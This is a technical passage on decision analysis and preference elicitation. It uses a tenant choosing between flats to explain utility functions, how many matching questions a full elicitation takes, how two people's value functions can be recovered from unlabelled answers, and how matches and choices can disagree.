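The multiplicative form needs much less checking than the table suggests. The appendix to Keeney's Woodward-Clyde study states the theorem for three or more criteria. If one criterion is utility independent of the rest, and each pair made up of it and one other criterion is preferentially independent of the rest, then the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. With n criteria, there are n conditions to check. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) argues that decision makers can reasonably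 judge such conditions, since each concerns either a trade-off between two criteria or a gamble on one.

### One gamble to turn value into utility

The analyst did most of this check before building the value function, when he tested {rent, commute} and {rent, area}. Rent has now passed the test for gambles, so utility is either linear or exponential in v, the tenant's additive value function scaled from 0 to 1. *Double-Exponential Utility Functions* notes that with only two criteria, the same conclusion requires each to be utility independent of the other.

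Her two answers of 1,720 euros show why so few functions qualify. That rent is worth about 22.4 points. In the worst flat the coin decided between totals of 0 and 50, and she would have taken 22.4 for sure. In the best flat it decided between 50 and 100, and she would have taken 72.4. Raising both outcomes by 50 points raised the sure equivalent by 50. Only linear and exponential functions behave like this for every gamble and every such shift, so if utility is not simply v, it is

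u = (1 − e^(−cv)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

The only unknown is c, which is positive for someone who is cautious about gambles on value and negative for someone who seeks them.

To find it, the analyst offers a coin flip between the best flat and the worst. He asks what rent would make a sure flat of 40 square metres, 40 minutes from work, exactly as good. She says 1,750 euros. That flat has 20 points for rent, 20 for commuting and none for area, so v = 0.4, and its utility must be 0.5:

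(1 − e^(−0.4c)) / (1 − e^(−c)) = 0.5.

Setting c = 0.8 gives 0.497 on the left and c = 0.85 gives 0.503, so the solution is about 0.82. Her answer about rent alone would have given the same figure, but less reliably, because a ten-euro error changes c by about 0.07 in the wide gamble and by about 0.26 in the gamble on rent.

The multiplicative constants can be calculated without asking further questions. K is e^(−c) − 1, or −0.56, and the kᵢ are 0.60 for rent, 0.39 for commuting and 0.27 for floor area. The kᵢ add up to 1.26, so they are not the same as the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1. In flats of 40 square metres, the mixed coin flip has an average utility of 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the all-or-nothing flip.

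P now has a utility of 0.789, R 0.667 and the fallback flat 0.141. Bidding for P has an expected utility of 0.659, slightly less than R's, so the tenant should sign for R. If c were below about 0.57, she should bid for P instead.

Only part of her caution about rent comes from her attitude to risk. The average rent in the coin flip was 1,500 euros, and she would pay 1,720 to avoid the toss. The midvalue of the rent range is 1,687.50, so the value curve accounts for 187.50 of the extra 220 euros. The other 32 or so comes from c. Abbas gives the general rule that risk aversion on any criterion is the sum of a part due to its value curve and a part due to risk aversion over value.

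This rules out separate attitudes to risk on each criterion. *Utility transversality* states that once the value function is fixed, there is "only one dimension of risk attitude". The 46 minutes for the commuting gamble is therefore a prediction, and if the tenant says 52 instead, something in the model is wrong.

As a further check, the analyst can ask her for the sure equivalents of two more coin flips, one between the worst flat and the flat with v = 0.4, and one between that flat and the best. The exponential formula predicts flats worth 18 and 66 points. If her answers are far from these, he can drop utility independence and draw the curve of utility against v through the points she gives. This takes more gambles but still only one curve. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) derives the general form of such utility functions, which needs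 a utility function for each criterion and a single function to combine them.

Whether utility independence holds depends on which value scale the exponential applies to. In an example that Abbas adapts from Ronald Howard, a person values consumption x and health y by the product x·y^η, where η sets the trade-off between them, and has an exponential utility over that product. The logarithm of the product is an additive value function, so preferential independence holds. But the person's risk aversion over consumption rises with health, so utility independence fails. Utility is exponential in the product but neither linear nor exponential in the sum of logarithms.

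### Gambles without trusting the probabilities

This analysis assumes that the tenant gives an even chance a weight of 0.5. Suppose instead that her utility is v, but she gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.4. She would then value the coin flip between the best and worst flats at 0.4, and the analyst would compute the same exponent of 0.82 even though her utility is linear in v. Her answer about rent would be 1,750 euros instead of 1,720, but a 30-euro difference is weak evidence for telling the two cases apart.

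Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe solved this problem in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996). Their gamble trade-off method builds a standard sequence in which the two sides of a coin do the work that two criteria did before. The analyst keeps commute and floor area fixed and offers two gambles. In one, the rent is 1,800 euros on heads and 1,900 on tails. In the other it is 2,000 on tails, and the tenant names the rent on heads that makes the gambles equally good. If q is the weight she gives to heads and x₁ is her answer, then

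q·[u(x₁) − u(1,800)] = (1 − q)·[u(1,900) − u(2,000)].

The analyst puts x₁ in place of 1,800 and asks again to find x₂. The right-hand side stays the same, so the step from x₁ to x₂ adds as much utility as the step from 1,800 to x₁, whatever q is. This works as long as heads always brings the lower rent, because people may weigh the better and worse outcomes of a gamble differently.

The two explanations for the tenant's caution now lead to different answers:

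| | Exponential utility, even chances taken as even | Utility equal to v, better outcome weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1,685 euros | 1,650 euros |
| Second answer | 1,497 euros | 1,333 euros |
| Steps in points of value | 9.2, then 9.9 | 12, then 12 |

Equal steps in value mean that utility is linear in v. Growing steps mean that each further point adds less utility.

This method needs at least two answers, where the coin flip between the best and worst flats needed one, because a single answer sets the size of the step but doesn't show the shape of the curve. The questions are also harder, since the tenant has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure flat. Errors carry over from one answer to the next, as in any standard sequence. If she says 1,675 instead of 1,685 and answers correctly from there, both steps come out at 10 points and the curve looks straight.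 Larger steps would show the bend more clearly, but only a few fit in the rent range.

Whether the tenant should sign for R or bid for P depends on which explanation is right. If her steps are equal and she wants to act on the real odds, the analyst can average the points, and she should bid for P.

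## How many questions a complete elicitation takes

When the outcomes are certain, five matching questions gave the analyst the tenant's whole value function. There were six unknown slopes, and he could choose one of them freely. The same count works for any number of criteria. If criterion i has Lᵢ intervals, the analyst knows the break points and the decision maker answers exactly, he needs

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − 1

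answers. That many are also enough, provided he can put each question where he wants it.

### Why fewer answers are not enough

Let N be the total number of intervals, which is also the number of unknown slopes. Each indifference answer gives one linear equation in the slopes, even if the two options differ on every criterion. The true slopes satisfy this equation, and so does any positive multiple of them.

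Suppose the analyst has only N − 2 equations. The slopes can then change in at least one way besides rescaling without breaking any of them. Moving the true slopes a little in that direction, while keeping them all positive, gives a second value function that isn't a rescaled copy of the first. A person with the second function would have answered every question as the decision maker did, so the analyst can't tell which function is hers. Choosing each question after hearing the last answer doesn't help, because both people's answers would have led him to the same questions. "None" answers don't help either, because each means that one change is worth strictly more than another, which stays true if the slopes move only slightly.

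In the flat example, four answers aren't enough even to determine which flat the tenant should take. Suppose the analyst skips the fifth question, the only one that involved rents below 1,600 euros. He then knows every slope except r₂. If r₂ is 0.03, as in the table, flat P beats flat Q by 71 points to 62. If r₂ is 0.08, the tenant's first four answers are the same, but Q beats P by 92 to 86.

### Joining up the intervals

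Drawing each interval as a dot and each matching question as a line between two dots shows why N − 1 answers are enough. If the changes in a question stay inside one interval on each criterion, the answer gives the ratio of two slopes. Once the lines connect all the dots, the analyst can set one slope to 1 and calculate the others from the ratios. Connecting N dots takes at least N − 1 lines. A connected network with exactly N − 1 lines has no loops and is called a tree.

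In the tenant's tree, four lines run from the upper rent interval to the two commuting intervals and the two area intervals. The fifth joins the lower rent interval to the commuting interval between 60 and 40 minutes. Any sixth line would close a loop, so the analyst can predict the answer it represents. For instance, the tenant should find a flat 20 minutes away for 1,600 euros as good as one 40 minutes away for about 1,267.

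An indifference question can't link just two intervals of the same criterion, because flats that differ only in rent, for example, involve no trade-off. The analyst can link any two intervals of different criteria by asking about a change in one that is small enough to offset within the other. A question can also cross a break point, but its equation then has at least three slopes.

Five answers are not enough if the questions are badly chosen. If the analyst asks one question for each of the four pairings of a rent interval with a commuting interval, the fourth answer follows from the other three. The fifth question can then connect one of the area intervals to these, but the other remains unconnected. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, give an extreme example for questions that ask which of two options someone prefers.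 If one option in every pair is better on all criteria, the answers can be predicted without knowing the weights, so no number of them helps to determine the weights.

With two criteria, we can draw the intervals of one as columns and those of the other as rows, so that each possible line becomes a rectangle where a column crosses a row. Auriau and colleagues find that L₁ + L₂ − 1 rectangles are necessary and sufficient, which is the same count. For rent and commuting, that is three of the four rectangles. Their result is for two people answering at once, when a rectangle may take more than one question.

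### Shapes and weights together

Finding the curves first and the weights afterwards doesn't change the number of unknowns. If all n criteria have L intervals, a curve that runs from 0 to 1 leaves L − 1 numbers to find. The weights add n − 1 more, because they sum to 1. The total is

n(L − 1) + (n − 1) = nL − 1.

For the flats, the five numbers are the three middle values (0.64, 0.67 and 0.6) and two ratios of weights.

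The analyst can still waste questions by asking for the weights separately. To find a curve by trade-offs, he measures each of its L intervals against some change on another criterion, so he uses L answers to find L − 1 numbers. The extra answer gives the curve's scale relative to that change. If he ignores it and asks for the weights anyway, he needs nL + n − 1 answers, or eight for the flats instead of five. The other three are useful only as checks.

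The number of answers grows slowly:

| Criteria | Intervals on each | Matching answers | Combinations of break-point levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 27 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 4 | 39 | 9,765,625 |

The last column shows how many options the analyst would have to value if he could assume nothing about how the criteria combine. It counts the ends of each range as levels. An eleventh criterion with four intervals would add four answers to the last row and multiply the combinations by five.

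The analyst may also want more intervals for accuracy. If a curve is smooth, doubling its intervals cuts the largest interpolation error to about a quarter. With ten criteria, going from four intervals on each to eight raises the number of answers needed from 39 to 79.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the analyst already knows the preferences are additive. To check this in the flats example, he has to test only two pairs of criteria, by Gorman's theorem. Testing two trade-offs for each pair at three levels of the third criterion takes twelve answers. If he chooses the four trade-offs well, they also give him four of the five equations he needs, so he needs only one more answer, for a total of thirteen. For ten criteria with four intervals each, the smallest sensible test repeats one trade-off for each of nine pairs, with all the other criteria moved from worst to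 best. This raises the total from 39 answers to 48.

Each unknown break point is one more number to find, so it takes at least one more answer. Locating the bend at 40 minutes took four answers (52, 44, 32 and 24 minutes). Two would have given both slopes if the analyst had already known where the bend was. An analyst who thinks he knows the break points may still want to test whether value is linear on each interval. This takes about one extra answer per interval, which would bring the total for the flats to around nineteen.

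One spare answer can reveal a mistake, but to locate a single wrong answer, the analyst needs every interval to appear in at least three questions. If an interval appears in only two questions and their answers conflict, either answer could be wrong. Each question covers two intervals, so locating the error takes at least 3N/2 answers, which is nine for the flats and sixty for the largest case in the table.

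Some established methods require far more judgments than the minimum. In MACBETH, which Bouyssou and Pirlot describe, the decision maker sorts differences in desirability into categories from weak to extreme. With ten criteria and five levels on each, comparing every pair of levels within each criterion takes 100 judgments, and comparing every pair of the twelve options that set the weights takes another 66. Each judgment is easier than a match, and the software can use the extra judgments to find inconsistencies.

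Finally, some questions have no answer within the range, such as what rent would make up for twenty extra minutes when the nearer flat costs 1,600 euros. From the answer "none", the analyst learns that twenty minutes are worth more than 600 euros at those rents, so r₂ must be below 0.033 if c₁ is 1. That bound is quite close to the true value of 0.03, but he needs an equation. He can always get one by reversing the question, as he did for the fifth answer. If the lower rent interval can't make up for the whole of a commuting interval, then that commuting interval can make up for the whole of the lower rent interval. In the worst case, reversing doubles the number of questions, to ten for the flats, but he can usually avoid it by asking about a smaller change first.

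### When each match takes several choices

If the tenant can't name a matching rent, the analyst can find it from her choices by halving the range. Suppose he wants the rent at which a flat of 40 square metres is as good as one of 60 square metres for 2,000 euros. He offers the smaller flat at 1,500 euros, and the tenant takes it. She also takes it at 1,750, refuses it at 1,875, takes it at 1,812.50 and at 1,843.75, and refuses it at about 1,859. The matching rent must lie between the last two figures. (It is 1,850.)

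Six choices narrow a range of 1,000 euros to 1/64 of its width, about 16 euros. At six choices per answer, the 5, 19 and 39 answers in the table require 30, 114 and 234 choices. If each choice takes half a minute, the 114 choices take nearly an hour.

Whether a 16-euro range is precise enough depends on the size of the amount being measured. If the analyst takes the midpoint, he is wrong by at most 8 euros. That is about 3% of the 250 euros the tenant would pay for the first twenty minutes off her commute, but nearly a third of the 25 euros she would pay for a cellar.

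A cleverer method could not do much better. A yes-or-no choice has two possible answers, so a series of Q choices can end in at most 2^Q different ways. Suppose there are m unknown numbers, and the analyst wants to place each within a fraction ε of its range. He has to distinguish about (1/ε)^m cases, so he needs

Q ≥ m·log₂(1/ε).

Finding each unknown to a precision of ε takes at least log₂(1/ε) choices. For a precision of 1/64 that is six, the same number that repeated halving takes, so 19 unknowns need at least 114. Allowing "they are equally good" as a third answer lowers this bound to 72, but reaching 72 would require about a third of the answers to be ties, and exact ties are rare.

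The bound counts whole series of answers, so it also covers methods that choose each comparison based on earlier answers, such as the method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026). The analyst can go below it only if he already knows something about the answers. For example, he may assume that each further minute saved is worth no more than the last. After the tenant matches the first twenty minutes at 1,750 euros, her answer for the next twenty must then lie between 1,750 and 2,000. The range is a quarter as wide, which saves two choices.

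Ge and colleagues prove that a search of this kind comes close to the bound for linear utility functions, which multiply each feature of an option by a weight and add the results. An additive value function with known break points has this form, with one weight for each interval. Since m weights that sum to 1 leave m − 1 unknowns, their method runs m − 1 searches in turn. A comparison may not split the remaining range exactly in half, but it always removes at least two fifths of it. The method takes on the order of m·log(√m/ε) comparisons in total, where ε is the distance between the estimated and the true list of weights. The √m appears because small errors in many weights add up.

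All of this assumes error-free choices. To handle errors, Ge and colleagues repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. The number of repetitions needed grows as 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability of a correct choice. The last steps of a search need the most repetitions, because they compare options that are almost equally good, so p is close to a half. If the tenant chooses correctly 60% of the time, the analyst needs about 65 repetitions for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Asking her the same question that often is impractical, and her answers would not be independent, because she would remember the earlier ones. The analyst should therefore stop halving the range when the tenant's choices start to waver.

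### What additivity saves

If the criteria interact, the analyst has more constants to find. The multilinear form, which allows for interactions among all the criteria, has 2ⁿ − 1 constants for n criteria, or 1,023 for ten.

Often only a few criteria interact. A generalized additive model is a sum of parts that may each depend on a small group of criteria instead of just one. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, state the condition for this model. The decision maker must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within each group.

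The tenant who would work at home in a larger flat would care less about her commute there, so her value function could have one part for rent and another for commuting and floor area together. With three levels on each criterion, the second part has nine values. The analyst can set the worst of them to zero and match the other eight against rent, which takes eight answers. He needs one more for the bend in the rent curve, making nine in total, compared with five for the additive model. Redefining the commute as minutes of travel a week would avoid the four extra questions if it made the additive model fit.

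The model is more useful when the groups overlap, since otherwise it is the same as merging the criteria in each group. Suppose the flats also have an energy rating with three levels, and the rating matters more in a large flat. Merging commute, area and energy rating into one criterion would give 27 combinations to value. Using one part for commute and area and another for area and energy rating leaves only 15 independent values.

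When groups overlap, the analyst can add points to every large flat in one part and subtract them in the other without changing any total, so the separate parts have no fixed meaning. The additive model doesn't have this problem. Braziunas and Boutilier solve it by fixing some criteria at reference levels. To ask about commute and area, the analyst holds the energy rating at its reference level, because it shares a group with area. Most questions then involve only a few criteria, which matters because people have trouble weighing more than five or six at once. The analyst also has to ask about complete options to put the parts on a common scale, but needs only two such questions for each group.

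The size of the saving depends on how many interactions he allows. For ten criteria with five levels each, after fixing the zero and the unit, the counts are:

| Model | Numbers to find |
|---|---|
| Additive | 39 |
| Generalized additive, five separate pairs | 119 |
| Generalized additive, nine pairs linked in a chain | 183 |
| Multilinear | 1,052 |
| No structure | 9,765,623 |

A few known interactions therefore add a manageable number of questions. Finding out which criteria interact is harder, and the table doesn't include the questions needed for that.

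### If more is better and nothing else is certain

Under the much weaker assumption that preferences are monotone, meaning that an improvement on any criterion never makes an option worse, finding the best option can take a number of bits of communication that grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* for two people with monotone utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1, so each person either likes an option or doesn't. An option is a list of d nonnegative scores, one for each criterion, whose squares sum to 1. The task is to find an option that exactly maximises the sum of the two utilities. For every even d, any procedure that succeeds with a probability of at least 2/3 needs 2^Ω(d) bits in the worst case.

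The proof uses options that have equal scores on half of the criteria and zero on the rest. There are 252 of these for ten criteria and 184,756 for twenty. Because the squares of an option's scores sum to 1, an option that is better on one criterion must be worse on another. The analyst therefore can't use monotonicity to infer from one option whether a person likes another. Each person may like any collection of these options, and the analyst has to find out whether both people like any of the same ones. This is a standard problem called set disjointness, and the communication it requires grows in proportion to the number of options. A comparison with three possible answers carries less than two bits, so the number of comparisons must grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

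The theorem covers only the worst case and an exact optimum, and it needs two people, since one person could name an option she likes. But learning both functions completely is at least as hard as finding the best option, because anyone who knew both functions could work out which option is best.

In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) study auctions in which people bid for bundles of items. They credit Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal with proving that if bidders' valuations are arbitrary monotone functions, finding even a nearly optimal division of the items takes exponential communication, whatever type of question is used. But if one of two bidders has a linear valuation, n + 1 questions are enough to find the best division of n items, however complicated the other bidder's valuation is. The auctioneer asks the first bidder for the value of each item,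 then shows those values to the second bidder as prices and asks what the second bidder would buy.

Learning a whole function can also take far more questions than making the decision it is for. Blum and colleagues give an example from Dana Angluin in which a buyer will pay a dollar for any bundle that contains a matching pair of shoes, and also for one secret bundle with a single shoe from each pair. With twenty pairs, finding the secret bundle by asking what the buyer would pay for different bundles takes more than 500,000 questions on average. But the number of questions needed to find the best division of the shoes between two such buyers grows only polynomially with the number of shoes.

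For linear utilities, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons, which formalizes the count above. They also give a method whose expected number of comparisons is at most on the order of d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)). This guarantee is weaker than Ge and colleagues', but the two methods needed nearly the same number of comparisons in simulations with six criteria. The newer method also handled noisy answers better in those simulations.

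They then tried it on people, who compared outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts on six criteria, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished made an average of 39.8 comparisons (range 17 to 74). Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 comparisons. Six criteria with straight-line values leave five unknowns, so each unknown took about eight comparisons. In ten further comparisons per person, the fitted weights agreed with 80% of the clear preferences. Some of the mismatches may come from careless answers, and some from value curves that bend. Allowing one bend in each curve would raise the unknowns to eleven and, at the same rate, the comparisons to nearly ninety.

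## Recovering two people's value functions from unlabelled answers

In every question so far, the analyst knew who was answering. Auriau and colleagues study whether he can recover two people's additive value functions when both people answer every matching question and he sees both answers without learning who gave which.

A supermarket that wants to stock what its customers like has to learn the preferences of different customer segments from answers that aren't labelled by segment. *Identification de plusieurs fonctions de valeurs additives à partir de préférences exprimées* (Auriau, Belahcène et al., 2025) uses the example of an online system that collects anonymous answers about electric cars from two drivers, one who makes short trips in town and one who drives long distances.

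The analyst needs the method below only if nothing links each person's answers to one another. An anonymous system could label each respondent's answers with a random number, and the analyst could then analyse the two people's answers separately.

### Two ways to join two pairs

Person A is the tenant. Person B would like to cycle to work, so the second 20-minute reduction in the commute matters more to B than the first. Starting from a rent of 2,000 euros, A would pay an extra 250 euros a month to go from 60 to 40 minutes and another 125 to go from 40 to 20. B would pay 100 for the first reduction and 200 for the second. The analyst sees the two amounts given for each reduction, 250 and 100 for the first and 125 and 200 for the second, but not who gave which.

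He can pair the answers in two ways, and the four numbers don't favour either. One person might pay 250 and then 125, and the other 100 and then 200. Or one might pay 250 and then 200, and the other 100 and then 125.

To find out, he asks what they would pay to go from 50 minutes to 30. That takes ten minutes from each interval, so each person's answer is half the sum of their two earlier amounts:

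| How the amounts belong together | Answers for 50 to 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| 250 with 125, and 100 with 200 | 187.50 and 150 euros |
| 250 with 200, and 100 with 125 | 225 and 112.50 euros |

The answers are 187.50 and 150, so the first row is right. Both rows add up to 337.50 euros, so an analyst who saw only the average answer could not have known which was right.

He still doesn't know which of the two people is the tenant, but he has both commuting curves.

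If the analyst asks k questions without such a check to link them, he can assign the answers to the two people in 2ᵏ ways. Half of these only swap the two people's names, so five questions leave up to 16 different pairs of value functions. The 39 questions that were enough for one person with ten criteria would leave up to about 275 billion. The analyst therefore has to link each new interval to the earlier ones before he goes on.

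### Questions inside one rectangle

In a single-rectangle question, both people's answers fall inside one rectangle of the grid formed by the intervals of two criteria. The analyst then gets two slope ratios from the answers, one per person.

He can always get them in at most two questions. Take the lower rent interval and the commute between 60 and 40 minutes, and suppose that B values every euro equally throughout the rent range. The analyst asks what rent would make a flat 60 minutes away as good as one 40 minutes away for 1,600 euros. B says 1,500, but A says "None", because even a rent of 1,000 would not be low enough. He then starts from B's answer and leaves the commute blank:

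(1,500, 60 min) ~ (1,600, ?)

B says 40 minutes, which only repeats the earlier trade-off, and A says 57. Both answers now lie inside the rectangle. If both people had first said "None", he would have started from 1,000 euros and 60 minutes instead. Each would then have valued the whole rent interval less than the twenty minutes, so both could have given a commute time.

### Questions across a break point

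A neighbouring-rectangle question starts in one interval and ends in the next. The question about going from 50 to 30 minutes is one example, but Auriau and colleagues leave the other criterion blank. They begin at the centre of a rectangle that the analyst has already dealt with, which for the flats is 1,800 euros and 50 minutes:

(1,800, 50 min) ~ (2,000, ?)

A says 28 minutes and B says 25. Each answer uses up the ten minutes before the break point and then some of the minutes after it. If Δ euros match m₁ minutes before the break point and m₂ after it, then, with r₁, c₁ and c₂ standing for the same slopes as before,

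c₂ = (Δ·r₁ − m₁·c₁) / m₂.

The analyst sets r₁ to 1 for both people, so c₁ is 12.5 for A and 5 for B. For each person he now has two possible values of c₂ from the single-rectangle question and two from the question across the break point:

| | From 125 and 200 euros | From 28 and 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A's c₂ | 6.25 or 10 | 6.25 or 5 |
| B's c₂ | 10 or 6.25 | 10 or 12.5 |

Only 6.25 for A and 10 for B appear in both columns. Auriau and colleagues write the same comparison as two equations in two unknowns. Each unknown is 0 or 1 and records who gave which answer.

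The opening question doesn't always work. Someone who valued each minute half as much as B does would need more than the remaining twenty minutes to make up for 200 euros, and would say "None". The analyst then halves both distances from the corner at 2,000 euros and 40 minutes, and asks again from 1,900 euros and 45 minutes. This person would now say 22.5 minutes, which is inside the range. If someone instead values minutes so highly that their answer falls short of the break point, the answer gives their slope before that point, and the analyst uses it to start closer to 40 minutes.

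### The order of work

Auriau and colleagues start with two criteria and look for a rectangle in which the two people give different answers. If the answers match in every rectangle they try, the two people have the same preferences. Otherwise, the analyst labels the two people A and B and sets the value of one unit on the first criterion to 1 for both.

He then completes these two criteria one interval at a time. For each new interval, he makes a single-rectangle measurement, then asks a question across the break point to connect that interval to the previous one.

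The first interval of a third criterion has no finished interval to join on to, so the analyst measures it against two different intervals of a finished criterion. Suppose B would give up a rent cut of 200 euros, at any starting rent, for a flat of 60 square metres instead of 40. A would give up a cut of 150 euros from a rent of 2,000, or 400 from a rent of 1,600. The analyst sees the unlabelled answers 150 and 200, then 400 and 200. The analyst already knows that A values a euro below 1,600 at 0.375 of a euro above it, and that B values every euro equally. If A had said 200 in the first pair, the second pair would have been about 533 and 150, so A must have said 150. The analyst then recovers the rest of the floor-area curve as before.

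The comparison fails if the value of euros above 1,600 relative to euros below 1,600 is the same for A and B. In that case, the analyst can measure floor area against one rent interval and one commuting interval instead. He already knows a pair of intervals on which A and B differ, because the procedure began by finding one.

### What the theorem promises

By the theorem, a finite number of matching questions is enough to identify both value functions. It assumes that both people answer exactly and that the analyst knows the break points. Both people must have the same list of break points, but the list can combine those of each person. If A's curve bends at 40 minutes and B's at 30, the analyst can use both levels for both people, which adds an interval. Every marginal value function must also strictly increase from worse levels to better ones. If B were indifferent between all commutes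 from 40 to 60 minutes, several commutes would be equally good answers to the same question.

Auriau and colleagues treat the task as a game. An adversary answers the questions and may secretly change both value functions, as long as some pair of functions still fits all the answers. The analyst wins by narrowing the possibilities to one pair. This standard is demanding because it rules out methods that succeed only when the people happen to have convenient preferences.

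### Counting the questions

The paper gives no total, but the order of work implies one. Let N be the number of intervals on all the criteria together and n the number of criteria. Suppose that the people differ in the first rectangle. In the best case, every single-rectangle measurement and every crossing takes one question, and the total is 2N − 3. For the flats this is nine:

| Part of the model | Fewest questions | Most, if each crossing takes one |
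|---|---|---|
| Upper rent interval and 60 to 40 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 40 to 20 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Lower rent interval | 2 | 3 |
| 40 to 60 square metres | 2 | 4 |
| 60 to 80 square metres | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

One person needed five. With ten criteria and four intervals on each, the best case is 77 questions, compared with 39 for one person.

The search for a suitable crossing always ends, but the number of halvings has no fixed limit because it depends on the two people's slopes. If a minute beyond the break point is worth half as much, the search may take another question, and the value of that minute can be arbitrarily small.

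The analyst can avoid the search by fixing both commutes and leaving the rent blank, as in the question about going from 50 to 30 minutes. He has already measured both commuting intervals against rent, so he knows neither person would pay more than 12.50 euros a minute before the break point or more than 10 after it. Going from 50 to 30 minutes is therefore worth at most 225 euros to either person, which fits inside the upper rent interval. If it didn't fit, he would choose a shorter reduction. Each crossing then needs only one question, and the whole procedure takes at most 3N + n − 6 questions, which is 15 for the flats and 124 for the larger case.

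### When the answers cannot separate two people

Auriau and colleagues list two cases in which their equations have no unique solution. In one, both people give the same answer to one of the questions, which is harmless. If A and B would both pay 125 euros for the last twenty minutes, it doesn't matter which answer is whose. If they agree only on the question across the break point, the wrong pairing would predict two different answers to it, so the analyst can still rule that pairing out.

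The other, more serious case occurs when the interval that should provide the link has the same value for both people, relative to the criterion used to measure it. The analyst then can't use a question that starts from that interval to work out which answer is whose. He can often use another interval as the link, but not always.

Suppose two people care only about rent and commuting, rents vary by just 100 euros, and each person values every euro equally. Commuting time is divided into three intervals. To save a minute in each interval, one person would pay 5, 10 and 15 euros, and the other 8, 10 and 20. The middle interval is twenty minutes long, so both value it at 200 euros, twice the largest possible difference in rent. No matching question can therefore compare a commute in the first interval with one in the third. As a result, two people who would pay 5, 10 and 20 euros, and 8, 10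 and 15, would give the same pair of answers to every question.

The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude this example. If the two people also differed on a third criterion, the analyst could use that criterion to measure the last commuting interval and tell the people apart. The missing condition therefore matters mainly when there are very few criteria or the two people agree about almost everything.

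### More people, other curves and mixed data

Auriau and colleagues leave open how to recover the value functions of more than two people. They expect the two kinds of question to extend easily, but a complete procedure is harder. With three people, there are six ways to match one set of answers to another, and one question that crosses the break point may not be enough to identify the right one. Suppose the three people would pay 5, 10 and 15 euros a minute before the break point, and the same amounts in some order after it. Their answers for going from 50 to 30 minutes are 150, 200 and 250 euros. These answers are consistent with the people who pay 5, 10 and 15 before the break point paying 10, 15 and 5 after it, respectively, but also with them paying 15, 5 and 10. Asking about going from 50 to 35 minutes would distinguish the two matchings, because that change gives unequal weight to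 the two intervals.

Work on a related problem suggests that the number of questions need not grow very fast. *Sample Complexity of Learning Mixtures of Sparse Linear Regressions* (2019) considers L hidden linear functions, each with at most k nonzero coefficients. Each question returns an answer from one function picked at random. Without noise, recovering the functions takes at least on the order of kL questions, and on the order of kL·log(kL) are enough. But those questions can combine the variables freely, whereas a tenant can only compare flats within the given ranges.

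Recovering marginal value functions of arbitrary shape is also an open problem. In a standard sequence, each question starts from the previous answer, but here the analyst has two previous answers. Suppose he asks which commute at 2,000 euros would match 60 minutes at 1,900, and A says 52 and B says 40. If he then starts from 52, he hears 44 and 36, and doesn't know which answer came from the person who said 52. Known break points let him avoid this problem.

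The theorem also assumes exact answers, which real people never give. *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) instead allows for inaccurate comparisons and inconsistent choices, in a method that divides customers into segments and learns each segment's preferences at the same time.

An earlier paper by the same authors, *Learning multiple multicriteria additive models from heterogeneous preferences* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2024), starts from data instead of questions. The data are choices between two options, made by several people, with no record of who made each choice. Their program sorts the choices into groups and fits an additive value function to each group. They show that this is computationally hard, and add a faster approximate method for large datasets, which they tested on synthetic data and a survey about cars.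 The identification theorem supports this kind of work, since there would be little point in searching for several value functions if even perfect answers could not determine them.

At a workshop in Brussels in April 2026, Auriau and colleagues presented simulations that connect the two projects. They measured how far apart two pairs of value functions can be when both fit every answer. The simulated people have four criteria, each divided into five intervals, and answer without error. They compared questions chosen one after another with questions fixed in advance, matches with choices, and labelled answers with unlabelled ones.

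## How people's indifference answers go wrong

So far the tenant has answered from her table, apart from an occasional slip, but real people have no such table. Some of their errors are random, and an analyst can reduce these by repeating questions and averaging the answers. Experiments have also found errors in a predictable direction. Repeating the same question reproduces these errors, so the analyst needs to ask a different one.

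### When a match and a choice disagree

The tenant answered that a flat for 1,750 euros that is 60 minutes away is exactly as good as one for 2,000 euros that is 40 minutes away, so she should be equally likely to choose either if the analyst offers her both. Paul Slovic tested this in 1975 by having people match pairs of options and later choose between them. They mostly chose the option that was better on the criterion they considered more important, which for the tenant would be the cheaper flat.

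Tversky, Sattath and Slovic named this the prominence effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988). In one problem, they compared two road-safety programmes. The first would hold casualties to 500 a year at a cost of 55 million dollars, and the second to 570 a year for 12 million. When people had to choose, 67% took the first. Other people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two equally good. Someone who answered that the first programme would have to cost 40 million to match the second must prefer the second when the first costs 55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured the first programme.

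The usual explanation is that people can choose using an argument about kinds ("lives matter more than money"), whereas matching requires them to give an amount, so they give more attention to the amounts. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* supports this. Judgments of strength of preference favoured the more important criterion as choices did, matches and money equivalents favoured it less, and ratings fell in between. Swing weights and direct midvalues are based on strength of preference, so they probably favour the most important criterion too.

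To check for this, the analyst can offer the tenant the distant flat at several rents, mixed in with other questions, and see where she switches. Suppose she still takes it at 1,850 euros but not above. Twenty minutes are then worth 150 euros according to her choices and 250 according to her matches. No third method can settle which is right, so he should show her both figures and ask which she would defend. He should also check whether the difference changes the ranking. With the lower figure, P drops from 71 points to 67 and still ranks above Q.

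### The blank level counts for too much

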